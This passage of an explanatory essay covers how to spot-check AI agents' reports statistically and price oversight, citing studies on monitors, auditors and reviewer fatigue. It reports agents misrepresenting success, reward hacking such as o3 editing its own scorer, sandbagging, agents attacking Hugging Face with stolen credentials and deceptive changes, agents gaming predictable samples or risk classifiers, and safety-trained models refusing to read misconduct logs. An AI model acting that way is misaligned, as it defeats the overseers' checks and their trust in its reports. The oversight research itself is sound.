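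Suppose the overseer of the TLS survey separates the 600 findings from machines with the recent OpenSSL version from the other 1,400. A reviewer checks 120 of the 600 and finds 14 errors, then checks 80 of the 1,400 and finds two. Overall, 16 of the 200 checked findings are wrong, or 8 percent, but this overstates the rate in the report because the reviewer deliberately checked more of the riskier group. The overseer has to weight each group by its size:

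(600/2,000) × (14/120) + (1,400/2,000) × (2/80) = 5.25 percent.

The true rate is 5 percent. A simple random sample of 200 would have given a similarly precise estimate but contained only about ten errors.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how much it matters how checks are divided among strata. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions into strata by the model's stated confidence, then ran 5,000 simulations of checking 200 answers. Dividing the checks equally among the strata gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, while dividing them in proportion to stratum size gave 2.46. By the standard formula, a simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal division was worse than not using strata, because it put too many checks in strata that contained few answers.

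Models' stated confidence is often a poor guide to how likely they are to be right. This did not bias these estimates, because Choi and colleagues used confidence only to form the strata and then sampled at random within each one. An overseer can likewise form strata from a rough guess about risk. If the guess is bad, the estimate will be somewhat less precise but still valid.

### Risk-ranked samples

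An overseer who only wants to correct errors can rank all the findings by risk and check the riskiest first. Advani tested this on customer-service runs in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. He trained a simple text classifier, based on words and word pairs, to separate false successes from real ones. He then calculated how many of the false successes a reviewer would find by checking the runs with the highest classifier scores.

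| Share of runs reviewed | False successes found with the classifier | Found with the best model judge | Found at random | Classifier's flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | About 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | About 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | About 20% | 31% |

A reviewer with time for a tenth of the runs would find about seven times as many false successes by using the classifier as by choosing runs at random. Half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, which is acceptable if a person examines each one but not if the organization acts on the flags without checking them.

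The comparison with the model judge favors the classifier. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the runs used to score the classifier but about 45 percent of those used to score the judge. A perfect judge that flagged a tenth of its runs could therefore have found only about 22 percent of the false successes. The actual judge found 13 percent, which is still poor, but the gap between the two methods is smaller than it appears in the table.

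The classifier also performed worse outside the domain it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, depending on the version. Adding 50 to 100 labeled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised the simplest version to between 0.79 and 0.83. A more complex version got worse with the same examples, probably because it fitted them too closely. An organization that wants a risk ranking should therefore expect to label a few hundred of its own cases first, and to do so again when its agents take on new tasks.

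### Getting the error rate from a risk-ranked sample

If a reviewer checks the 200 riskiest findings in the TLS survey and 50 are wrong, the overseer knows that the report contains at least 50 errors. But the overseer can't determine the report's overall error rate from these checks alone. It would be 2.5 percent if the other 1,800 findings are all correct, but it could be far higher if the ranking is poor.

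The remedy is to give every finding a known chance of selection. Suppose the reviewer also checks a random 180 of the remaining 1,800 findings and finds five errors. Each of those findings had a one in ten chance of selection, so each error represents about ten. Adding the 50 errors already found gives an estimated total of 50 + 5 × 10 = 100, or 5 percent of all 2,000 findings. The estimate is rough, because the results are consistent with a rate of about 3 to 7 percent, but the ranking no longer biases it.

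In *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), Zrnic and Candès developed this idea into a method that has people check mostly the cases where a model is uncertain. If a finding with only a 1 percent chance of selection is checked and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 100 errors and can dominate the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that with poor uncertainty scores, the method can produce noisy estimates and wide ranges. Giving every finding a minimum chance of selection, such as one in ten, is safer.

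Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, makes better use of an automated check that has covered everything. The check supplies a first estimate, and a random human sample measures how far off it is. For a simple rate, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, the estimate is

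average of the automated verdicts + average of (human verdict − automated verdict),

where a verdict is 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "correct". The first average covers all the findings, and the second covers only those that people checked.

For example, the scan on separate machines contradicted 147 of the 2,000 findings, or 7.35 percent. A reviewer checks 200 of the findings at random and disagrees with the scan on seven. The scan had contradicted six correct findings and missed one wrong one. The average correction is (1 − 6)/200, or −2.5 percentage points, which lowers the estimated error rate to 4.85 percent. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample, is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.5 for an estimate from the 200 human checks alone.

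That gain is modest and depends on the scan. If the scan had raised 95 false alarms instead of 57, combining the two sources would have been no more precise than the human checks alone. Song and colleagues note that the basic method is not always more efficient and describe versions that give a poor predictor less weight. They also warn against "double-dipping", which means using the same human labels both to train the automated check and to correct it. This makes the check look more accurate than it is and the range around the estimate too narrow.

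Gao and colleagues combine automated judgments with selective human checks. The automated judges need not be accurate or independent of one another, but every item must have some chance of a human check. On records from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

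### Why agreed findings need random checks

People naturally look first at findings on which the channels disagree, and this is the right place to look for errors. In the TLS survey, checking all 185 contradicted findings will reveal 90 errors, while checking 185 of the 1,815 uncontradicted findings at random will reveal about one error.

Ten errors remain in that larger group. A reviewer would need about 470 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, according to the formula for a finite batch, or nearly 590 if the reviewer catches only 80 percent of the errors they check. Few overseers would do that many checks just to correct one more line.

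A much smaller sample can show whether the channels share a fault, which is more important. If the second client had used the agent's library settings, it would have let through 73 wrong findings among 1,878. Checking about 75 at random would then give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. If a sample of that size contains no errors, a shared fault on this scale is unlikely, though some agreed findings could still be wrong.

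*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies the same reasoning to systems that release some answers without human review. To learn the error rate of the released answers, experts have to evaluate answers that the system would release, because their results on the difficult cases it passes to people can't be used to estimate it.

In a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance program, reviewing unflagged cases as well as those flagged by AI made the program less vulnerable to errors the AI missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumed that AI could detect some types of payment error but not others. When the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought 27 there. When the AI flagged only 60 percent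 of those errors, the numbers were 17 and 25.

### What reviewers miss

All these calculations depend on the reviewer's miss rate, and recent studies suggest that it can be high. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent).

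In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required tests, but in 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code kept a running total of charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge together with an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

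Participants' confidence did not help identify the defects they had missed. They rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of those cases. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the difference may be the time it took to repair the code. Programming skill was also associated with success, but experience with AI agents was not.

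People may also defer to an agent because its method seems sensible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company judged a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 73 percent of the answers correctly when they saw the agent's ordinary display of its steps, and 77 percent when they saw a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The difference is too small to mean much in such a small study.

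Participants missed many wrong answers, which those figures don't show. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the new display prevented only two false alarms. The new display also made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. In an earlier round of the research, participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

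Attention also declines with repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands as they worked. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

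Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers were not risking their own files, and approving commands in the middle of other work is different from sitting down to check a finding. In the company's data on ordinary use, users approve 97 percent of individual requests but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that the form of the request matters, although plans may simply need more changes.

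More human review can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every alert uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so a system that sends everything to a person can be less safe than one that sends fewer cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes this approval fatigue and adds that the amount of material relevant to an overseer is massive. These are reasons to keep a spot-check sample small enough for reviewers to examine each finding properly.

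It is unclear how far these results apply to professional reviewers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the research on human oversight consists of controlled studies with artificial tasks, so an organization needs to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The overseer can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by mixing findings with known answers into the sample. Suppose a reviewer receives 50 findings that the overseer knows to be wrong, scattered among the real ones, and catches 40. The estimated catch rate is 80 percent, but with a test of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66 to 90 percent. To bound the error rate below 1 percent, the overseer would need 373 checks that find no errors if the catch rate is 80 percent, about 450 if it is 66 percent, and about 760 if it is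 39 percent, the rate that Dissanayake and colleagues observed.

As in the test of the two scanning programs, the planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones, and the overseer can use the same test servers. Some planted findings should be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The overseer also has to spread the planted findings across the whole session to see whether the reviewer's performance declines, and remove them before anyone acts on the report.

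Reviewers should know that the sample contains planted errors, but not where they are. Telling them afterward what they missed may help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw their results after three tasks, and their success with hidden defects rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Their checks produced relevant evidence more often, and they interpreted it better, though they did not check more frequently. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

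A reminder may help only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people and may be due to chance, but it is a reason to plant errors throughout a session and not only at the start.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

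The agent should not be able to predict which findings a person will check. If the reviewer always takes the first 100 lines of the TLS survey, the sample will never include the final 150 servers, which the agent did not test. An agent that has learned this habit from its instructions or from records of earlier reviews could also take more care over those 100 lines than over the rest.

If an organization always spot-checks the same kind of finding and keeps the prompts and models that do best, it will gradually select agents that do well on those findings. This can happen without any agent deliberately deceiving anyone. The measured error rate will fall even if the rest of the work gets no better.

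The simplest precaution is to draw the sample after the agent has submitted its report and can no longer change it, using random numbers generated outside the agent's environment. Some tools use a fixed rule instead. *Transect* (2026), which helps people analyze long agent runs, selects some of its judgments for spot checks through a repeatable draw for each item, with a 5 percent chance by default. An auditor can repeat the draw to confirm that nobody picked convenient cases. But if an agent knew the rule and the identifiers of its findings, it could work out the sample in advance. Adding a secret number to the calculation and revealing it only after the review would prevent this while keeping the draw repeatable.

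A risk ranking can be predictable too. When Advani had a model rewrite only the closing messages of 50 failed runs to sound confident, the classifier's verdict changed in ten. An agent could therefore change how its reports rank through wording alone, which is another reason to choose part of every sample at random.

Even an unpredictable sample deters or detects repeated failures much better than isolated ones. Suppose a reviewer checks 10 percent of the findings and catches 80 percent of the errors among them. A single false entry has a 92 percent chance of being missed. The chance of missing all of 20 false entries is about 19 percent, and for 150 it is practically zero. Random checks would almost certainly expose the agent's false claim to have tested those last 150 servers, provided the reviewer compares each sampled entry with the transcript. They would probably miss one false entry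 about the supplier that handles the company's payroll, so a person should check that supplier every time.

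## Deciding how much checking to pay for

Having a person check the payroll supplier is an easy decision, because the check costs little and a false entry could cost a lot. For the other 1,999 servers, the overseer must work out whether a check costs more than the errors it would prevent.

### What a check costs

Computing is the most visible cost. It includes scanner time and fees for any model that reads transcripts. Providers charge these fees by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Access and instruments cost more at the start, because somebody has to set up separate credentials, a log the agent can't reach and a program that compares two copies of a database. People then have to examine whatever the checks flag, including false alarms.

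Delays in checking can also disrupt work. MINT Lab's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of vetting its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models. By spring 2026, new environments were arriving faster than the company could vet them, and flagged cases were waiting for human review. In April, Anthropic froze the environments for roughly a month and required every one to be recertified. Reviewers had also sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use. A check that raises many false alarms takes up reviewers' time and makes this mistake more likely.

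Giving checkers access adds some risk. Each new account has credentials that could leak, and a model that reads transcripts may see customers' data or instructions planted by an attacker. In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first found working credentials for it exposed on the internet, according to METR. A checker with read-only access can't change the data but could still leak it.

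### The rule

A check is worth buying when the expected loss it prevents exceeds its full cost. As before, let *b* be the base rate of wrong findings, *m* the check's miss rate and *f* its false alarm rate. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong finding that nobody corrects, *c* the cost of running the check on one finding, and *h* the cost of having a person investigate a contradiction. Finally, let *d* and *r* be the costs of delay and added risk per finding. The check is worth buying if

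*b*(1 − *m*)*L* > *c* + [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]*h* + *d* + *r*.

The left side is the chance that the finding is wrong and the check catches it, multiplied by the loss. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the check contradicts the finding, rightly or wrongly, and so creates work for a person.

The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate. A server wrongly cleared in the TLS survey might cause no trouble for years or expose a supplier's data next week. An overseer who can't estimate *L* can calculate the loss at which the check would break even and judge whether a typical error would cost more.

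Estimates of the base rate depend on what counts as an error. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37 percent of coding reports. An overseer who multiplied the 37 percent rate by the loss from a severe error would greatly overestimate the value of checking.

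The formula also takes the agent's error rate as fixed, but checking can change how an agent behaves. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) starts from the standard result in the economics of law enforcement that people are deterred when the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is large. The penalty for a person is limited by what they have to lose, but an AI developer chooses its size in training. In the paper's model, rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance what the auditor will inspect. Otherwise, the developer has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from misconduct, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping. More auditing also leaves the remaining violations better hidden, which would raise the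 miss rate.

Some checks change behavior much more than others for the same money. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets credit from an automatic grader without properly doing the task. During training on programming problems, a more reliable verifier audited some of the answers that a weak grader had passed. Auditing the groups of answers where hacking was rewarded eliminated it within about ten training steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, auditing groups at random left hacking in 36 to 52 percent of answers late in training, compared with 53 percent without audits. The targeted audits also used about half as many of the verifier's labels, because there was less and less hacking to audit. Random audits may therefore be a poor way to reduce an error rate, although random samples are still needed to estimate it.

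### Pricing the survey

Suppose that in the TLS survey a human check takes 20 minutes and costs $15, and a second-client check costs $0.05. Both prices are invented. Having people check all 2,000 findings would cost $30,000 and take 667 hours, or nearly 17 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Some suppliers would change their settings before the reviewer finished.

Running the second client on everything costs $100. Its results contradict 185 findings, of which 90 are wrong. Having people review all 185 costs $2,775, which brings the total to $2,875 and leaves about ten errors. Leaving out delay and risk, the formula gives a break-even loss of about $32 per error, so this plan is worth buying unless errors do very little harm.

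A plan that passes this test may not be the best one. For example, the overseer could run a third client on the 185 contradicted findings and send people only those it also contradicts. If the third client's errors are as common as the second's and independent of them, it will contradict 81 of the 90 wrong findings and about five of the 95 correct ones. The table assumes that people catch every error in the findings they check.

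| Plan | Total cost | Errors left | Cost of each additional error caught, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | 100 | – |
| People check what both clients contradict | About $1,400 | 19 | $17 |
| People check what the second client contradicts | $2,875 | 10 | $164 |
| People check everything | $30,000 | 0 | $2,713 |

Catching an error by hand costs $300 on average, but the last ten errors cost more than $2,700 each to catch. If an uncorrected error costs the company $500 on average, the $2,875 plan is the best of the four. If it costs $100, the overseer should use the third client and accept 19 errors.

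Almost all of the $2,875 pays for people's time. Halving the second client's false alarm rate would save about $710, seven times what it costs to run that client on the whole survey. An overseer with money to spend on better software should therefore consider reducing false alarms before making the scans cheaper.

### When the cheaper plan is wrong

The $2,875 plan treats all suppliers alike. Suppose that 40 of them handle payroll or medical data, and that an error about any one of these would cost $50,000. After the second client has agreed with the agent, each finding still has about a 0.55 percent chance of being wrong, so the expected loss is about $275 per supplier. A $15 human check is therefore worth buying for all 40, at a total cost of no more than $600. For an ordinary supplier, if the second client agrees with the agent, a human check is worth buying only if an error would cost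 more than about $2,700.

The plan also fails if the second client shares the agent's faulty library settings. It would then contradict only 122 findings, so the bill would fall to $1,930, but 73 errors would remain. An overseer who looked only at the bill and the number of contradictions would think this client was the better buy. Having a person check a random 75 of the agreed findings costs $1,125 and gives a 95 percent chance of exposing a shared fault of this size. This check brings the original plan's total to $4,000, still far below $30,000.

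People may also miss errors. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors in what they check, the $2,875 plan leaves 28 errors and checking everything by hand leaves 20. Checking everything therefore costs $27,125 more and catches only eight more errors, at about $3,400 each.

The plan is less attractive when the agent is very accurate. If only two of the 2,000 findings were wrong, the second client would still raise about 100 false alarms, and correcting an error would cost about $900 on average. In a small survey, the set-up cost could outweigh the savings. The second client saves about $13.56 per finding compared with checking everything by hand, so if setting it up took $2,000 of an engineer's time, it would recover that cost after about 150 findings.

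### What long investigations have cost

Finding out what a large group of agents did over several days is much more expensive. For METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR estimates that the analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits, which pay for access to a model, for free. The estimate does not include the time of the investigators or of the nine OpenAI researchers who answered their questions.

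The investigators were supposed to make a single two-day visit. They initially worked with about 285 selected transcripts, and OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about how the datasets had been constructed and what was missing. OpenAI eventually gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they had already seen, and raised their rate limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

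Since nobody could read all this in six days, the investigators relied on what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents" built on GPT-5.6 Sol. They checked the agents' work in several ways:

- They spot-checked the agents' findings by hand as far as they could. This was difficult because a message or a piece of reasoning often made no sense without a lot of context, and the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis.
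- They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the action that had sent each one. This tested whether the transcripts were complete. They concluded that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.
- They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and compared the results with exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.
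- They had a second analysis agent review one of the first agent's accounts. An attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under an innocent description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and the second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

The last check was probably the least independent, because both analysis agents used the same model. The other checks exposed mistakes, some of them late. One agent had left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another had invented differences between two datasets. A scan for altered tool calls flagged 96 transcripts but missed several other cases that the investigators found. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that an investigation without AI would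 have been infeasible in the time they had.

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it looked for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. In July, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic says it used an agentic search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, and one contained a fourth incident.

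Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million, or about 2 percent. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic does not give a price, but the second search must have been much shallower than METR's. At $300 each, reviewing 9.2 million transcripts would have cost nearly $2.8 billion. A shallow search can still work if the incidents leave obvious traces, but finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that this search worked. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. To show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate was below 5 percent, Anthropic would have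 to plant 59 realistic incidents and find all of them.

### The price of false alarms

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* described a study in which AI auditors caught about 98 percent of reward hacking. The study is evidently the pilot in Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which tested whether models could find misbehavior in other agents' logs.

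Hall and Thompson used a dataset described in METR's *MALT* (2025). It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems, and human reviewers had labeled some of the transcripts for misbehavior. METR's test in 2025 found that the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of misbehavior at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and added a second dataset of risky behavior from ordinary use.

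At the same false alarm rate, their best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs below its ability. In one case that every auditor recognized, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that the work always passed. The sandbagging result is less certain to apply in practice because researchers typically produced those cases by telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning.

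According to OpenTools, the auditors raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. This ratio depends on how common reward hacking is in the logs. If the auditors catch 98 percent of cases and have a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the ratio would occur when about 3.3 percent of the logs contain reward hacking. The table applies the same two rates to 100,000 logs and assumes that human review costs $15 per flag.

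| Share of logs with reward hacking | Real cases caught | False alarms | Review cost per real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,800 | 4,500 | $22 |
| 3% | 2,940 | 4,850 | $40 |
| 1% | 980 | 4,950 | $91 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 4,995 | $780 |

From the first row to the last, the number of real cases caught falls by 99 percent, but the total bill falls by only about 64 percent because the false alarms remain. As an organization's agents improve, it will therefore get worse value for money from the same auditor unless it also reduces the false alarm rate.

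Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. For an estimate, people need to check only a random sample of the auditors' verdicts and use the results to correct the total, as in prediction-powered inference. The cost then depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be, and much less on the number of logs.

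An organization can spend less on computing by auditing fewer actions. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) found that auditing only the actions selected by rules that require little computing reduced token use from 47,800 to 14,600 per run. It also lowered the share of harmful runs detected from 81.5 to 72.8 percent and the share of safe runs with false alarms from 11.8 to 5.9 percent.

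### When somebody else pays for the check

Sometimes the people who have to check an agent's findings are not the ones who run it. When an agent reports a flaw in open-source software, the program's maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to find out whether it is real. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week and that some now receive hundreds at once. He gives two to eight hours of unplanned work as an example of a burden on a maintainer.

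At first, the main complaint was that the reports were bad. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a February 2026 talk in which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a stream of low-quality reports but also some flaws that only AI tools had found. The curl project stopped paying for reported vulnerabilities because of the bad reports. Stenberg writes that the bad reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that the problem is now "high volume, high quality."

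Better reports did not reduce the work. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing in May that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024, and that he was working more than ever. The reports are often hundreds of lines long. According to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, about 15 to 16 percent of curl's reports turn out to describe vulnerabilities. If each report took two to eight hours to check, the team would spend roughly 13 to 52 hours for every vulnerability it confirmed. Many of the other reports describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, so the time spent on them is not all wasted.

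The cost rule gives the wrong answer if the agent's operator leaves out the time maintainers spend checking reports. A report that costs $1 to produce but takes six hours to check looks cheap to the operator. An operator who counted the maintainers' time would reproduce each flaw on a clean machine before reporting it, send the reproduction with a short description, and limit the number of reports to what the maintainers can handle.

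### Costs that fall and costs that grow

Some checks cost less per job as agents do more jobs. Suppose a program that rereads a database after each job costs $4,000 to write and $1 to run. The cost per job is $41 if the agent does 100 jobs and $1.40 if it does 10,000. This kind of check works for any claim whose correct result somebody can specify in advance, such as which 160 rows should have a new status.

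The cost of human review does not shrink in the same way. A survey of 20,000 servers with the same error and false alarm rates would produce 1,850 contradictions, which would cost $27,750 to resolve. The overseer can avoid some of this cost by looking for common causes. Once a reviewer has traced a few contradictions to the agent's OpenSSL settings, a corrected client can retest all the affected servers for five cents each.

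Such savings are smaller for novel findings. When an agent reports a new kind of software flaw, nobody has a program ready to test for it, and a reviewer has to learn how that part of the software works. Any test written for it may never be useful again. If agents spend a larger share of their time on new problems, the average cost of checking a finding will probably rise.

Long causal arguments are also expensive to check, because one bad step can invalidate the conclusion. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had a researcher carry out the same experiments honestly and with deliberate sabotage. Human auditors had the complete record of an experiment, help from AI and permission to run their own tests, but after 90 minutes they were barely better than chance at telling whether it had been sabotaged. At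 the survey's rate of $45 an hour, each audit would cost $67.50 in human time. Combining several auditors' reports uncovered more sabotage, but the overseer would have to pay for every audit and then decide which of the conflicting explanations to believe.

Stein, Brown and colleagues point out in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures become visible only when a reader compares several transcripts. A judge that reads one transcript at a time will miss them, and giving an agent the whole collection does not scale. The 1,300 transcripts in METR's investigation form about 844,000 pairs, so nobody could compare every pair in depth. The investigators instead traced messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them, which required a record of the messages.

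### Should agents do the checking?

The best argument for delegating checks to agents is that otherwise there would often be no check. People could not have read METR's transcripts in six days, let alone the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. Human reviewers also aren't a reliable standard. In the sabotage experiment, the best models did about as well as the human auditors or better, even though the models were not allowed to run tests.

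Delegation may also become cheaper. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. It matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure of auditing quality. Their first two training methods failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, but they had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms low. An organization that rewards a checking agent for the number of problems it reports could easily teach it to manufacture findings too.

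The first argument against delegation is that agents miss findings. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tested models on the logs of another incident, in which agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board. The researchers took 38 findings from a report that human investigators had already published, all of which could be derived from the logs. The best models recovered about half of them. This result may understate the models' value, since they received no credit for true findings that weren't in the human report.

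Giving a model more time to investigate did not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, which also counted the quality of its summary, rose from 29 percent with a ten-minute limit to 48.6 percent with two hours, but GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes. The most capable model may also be unusable, because safety training can make a model refuse to read records of misconduct. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request in this test, and Hall and Thompson also ran into refusals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.

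A checking agent may also be biased toward the agent it is checking. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and an agent's reasoning had similarly misled Anthropic's monitor. About 5 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

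How much checking is needed depends on what the checking agent reports. If it reports a problem and cites the tool call that shows it, a person can look at that one call, perhaps for $15. If it reports that 9.2 million transcripts contain no further incidents, no single transcript can confirm that. To test the answer, the overseer has to plant known incidents and see whether the agent finds them, have people read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared, or run a search that works differently. If anyone will rely on the agent having found nothing, the budget for the search should include at least one of these tests.
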